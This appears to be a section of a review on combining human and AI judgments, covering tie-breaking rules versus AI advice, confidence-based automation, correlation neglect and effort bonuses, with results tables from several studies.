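*Beyond AI advice* tests an arrangement in which nobody sees the AI's answer before judging. One person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and a second person decides only if they disagree. When there are two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote among the two people and the AI.

The researchers applied this rule to ten existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, detecting deepfakes, classifying reviews, judging headlines and predicting rearrest. For each case, they matched the AI's verdict with every possible pair of unaided people and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

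The rule was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27). Accuracy was 10.4 points higher with the rule than with advice where the AI was right, but 11.9 points lower where the AI was wrong. The rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases.

The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements between the first person and the AI:

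| Disagreements | Settled correctly by the first person after advice | Settled correctly by a second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed a view mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right. Someone new to the question had no earlier answer to defend, but often made the same mistake as the AI. At these rates, advising the first person would settle more disagreements correctly than asking someone new if the AI were wrong in more than about 53 per cent of them. In the data, it was wrong in about 38 per cent.

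Advice can also do better than the rule when the second person is often wrong. On fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right only 51 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the rule would be right about 70 per cent of the time, while someone who copied the AI would be right 87 per cent of the time. This task produced all three of the 16 comparisons with explained advice that favoured advice. In five datasets that allowed people to be ranked by skill, the rule also did worse than advice when the second person came from the least accurate third. It did much better when that person came from the most accurate third, so an organisation should use its best people to break ties.

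The rule used a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, whereas people with advice worked alone, so some of the gain may come from having another opinion. The researchers also recombined old judgments instead of running a live trial, in which a second person who knew that every case they received was disputed might judge differently.

In all ten datasets, the rule raised the share of positives that were correctly identified, but it did the same for negatives in only five. If a positive is a cancer and the candidate is "this lesion is harmless", catching more positives means fewer false accepts. But these figures combine cases the AI judged correctly with cases it misjudged, so they don't show how the rule changes the harm from wrong endorsements or wrong disputes.

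### The rule can favour either error

An organisation can choose a rule based on how much harm each of the two errors does. The table shows the results of four arrangements for the 1,000 candidates in the worked example. It assumes that people's errors are independent of the AI's within each group, the correct candidates and the wrong ones.

| Arrangement | False accepts | False rejects | Second opinions | Cost if a false accept costs 10 |
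|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the AI's advice | 63 | 76 | 0 | 706 |
| Second person breaks ties | 61 | 38 | 268 | 646 |
| Accept only if person and AI both accept | 24 | 188 | 0 | 428 |
| Accept if either accepts | 116 | 12 | 0 | 1,172 |

Having a second person break ties halves the false rejects but barely changes the false accepts. Requiring both to accept makes more errors in total, but it does much less harm when false accepts are weighted this heavily, and it needs no second person. If both errors did equal harm, breaking ties would be best, provided the 268 second opinions were not too much of a burden.

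### Which cases to automate and what to disclose

An organisation can also let the AI decide some cases alone, as in the routing by confidence described earlier. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for choosing those cases and deciding what to tell people about the rest. The method requires an estimate of how often people are right at each level of AI confidence, which the researchers obtained from a fact-checking experiment.

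In that experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia and could search the web. GPT-4o, which could not, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements rated 70 per cent likely to be true were true.

When the AI's probability was 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, so they added useful information. When it was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow the AI. The method therefore lets the AI decide those statements and gives people the rest, along with the AI's probability. The method discloses that probability in full because more precise information helped people more than it reduced their effort. If a confident AI had made people much lazier, hiding some of its confidence could have been better.

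The researchers then tested five arrangements on new participants. The figures for human time count automated statements as zero seconds.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
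| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time. Automating the cases where the AI was confident did better than either the AI alone or people with its advice. On the remaining cases, where the AI's probability was uncertain and so of little use to people, showing it to them made no detectable difference.

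People lost accuracy mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7 per cent of the errors people made when they could see the AI's probability came from combining it badly with what they knew. They found no sign that people gave the AI's probability too little weight, but separating that from overconfidence requires a model of how people form beliefs.

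These results measure total accuracy, so the effect on false accepts and false rejects is unknown. The cut-offs also treat the two errors as equally bad. The AI automatically accepts a statement rated 70 per cent likely to be true, although three in ten such statements are false. If a false accept were ten times as bad as a false reject, the threshold rule would require a rating of at least 91 per cent. The method can be used for other objectives, but the bands would have to change.

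A better AI would also leave less for people to do. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They calculated this from the original participants' behaviour and did not run an experiment with the newer model.

### Counting the same evidence twice

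Agreement between a person and an AI is strong evidence only if they have different reasons for their answers. Suppose the odds that a program is correct are 4 to 1, and it passes a test that correct programs are three times as likely to pass as incorrect ones. The odds rise to 12 to 1. If an AI then endorses the program because of the same test, the odds should stay at 12 to 1. A programmer who treats the endorsement as new evidence multiplies by three again and gets 36 to 1.

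This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. It can produce a false accept when the shared evidence wrongly favours the program, and a false reject when that evidence wrongly counts against it. Rules for combining judgments have the same weakness. In the worked example, a rule that requires both the person and the AI to accept a candidate lets through 24 wrong candidates if the person's errors are independent of the AI's. The rule lets through 33 if people alone would accept 33 of the 60 wrong candidates that the AI endorses, as in the earlier example of shared blind spots.

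Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model when this mistake makes help from an AI harmful. In their model, a person and an AI each hold a number of equally informative clues. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who ignores the overlap adds up the evidence as follows:

Total evidence = own evidence + β × AI's evidence

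Here β is the person's trust in the AI, and a β of 1 gives its evidence full weight. Improving a weak AI can make the team less accurate when:

λ > 1 − β ÷ 2

If a person fully trusts the AI, its advice can make their judgment worse only when they already have more than half of its clues. Suppose someone has ten clues and the AI has two of the same ones. Adding the AI's evidence to their own counts those two clues twice, so they can outweigh better evidence among the other eight. As the AI improves, more of the person's clues are counted twice. Eventually most of them are, which makes their weights more even, and the AI's new clues add enough to make up for the remaining distortion.

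The harm in this model is usually small. For example, suppose a person who is right 76.0 per cent of the time alone trusts the AI fully and already has 90 per cent of its clues. As the AI's accuracy rises from 50 to about 65 per cent, the team's accuracy falls from 76.0 to 75.1 per cent. It then rises again, passing 76.0 per cent once the AI is right about 74 per cent of the time. If the person gives the AI's evidence double weight, the team's accuracy falls as low as 73.3 per cent.

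Kong and colleagues also applied the model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with an AI. They estimated an overlap of 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model. People gave the AI's evidence only about 29 per cent of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the overlap would have to exceed 86 per cent before a better AI could make the team worse.

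The data therefore show no such harm. People were right 85.1 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 79.5 per cent with the weaker Llama. The researchers also reject the idea that people ignored the overlap completely. People's larger problem was that they trusted the stronger model too little, since GPT-4o alone was right 88.4 per cent of the time. A simulated rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama, perhaps because people could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule could not take into account.

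Both the model and the data concern total accuracy. The model also treats the two possible answers symmetrically, so it can't predict whether double counting would cause more false accepts or more false rejects in a task where most candidates are correct.

### Paying people to work out the answer

*When Thinking Pays Off* extends the earlier model of checking effort, in which people may follow a less accurate AI to save effort, by adding a bonus for people who solve the problem correctly themselves. The incentive to defer too much disappears when the bonus equals the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right. In the earlier example, a bonus of half a unit would raise the confidence at which the person accepts a recommendation from 75 to 100 per cent.

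The researchers tested two bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either took the label or solved the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a *static* bonus of 3 pence for each image they solved correctly themselves. The last group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a *dynamic* bonus of 6 pence for solving an image correctly themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

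| Images and measure | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI usually better: took the AI's label | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| AI usually better: final answer right | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People usually better: took the AI's label | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| People usually better: final answer right | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people less willing to accept the AI's label, including on images where the AI was usually better. Overall accuracy was 64.3 per cent without a bonus, 63.2 per cent with the static bonus and 65.3 per cent with the dynamic one. The paper reports these differences as highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The 7-point gain from the dynamic bonus on images where people were usually better is more promising,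 but also uncertain with so few participants.

The static bonus encouraged people to cheat. They could choose to solve an image and then submit the AI's label to collect the bonus. Their answers matched the AI's in this way 45 per cent of the time with the static bonus, 32 per cent with the dynamic one and 17 per cent without a bonus. Some of these matches were probably honest, but several participants admitted to choosing to solve images just for the money when they already agreed with the AI. This copying also explains how people took the AI's label less often without losing accuracy on the images where the AI was better.

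The experiment's results do not include false-accept or false-reject rates. Taking a wrong label is a false accept, but declining a correct label is not necessarily a false reject, because the person could still submit the same label. Hiding the AI's label until people had answered would prevent the copying. But the dynamic bonus would still pay nothing extra when the AI is confident, so it would give people no added reason to check the AI's confident mistakes.
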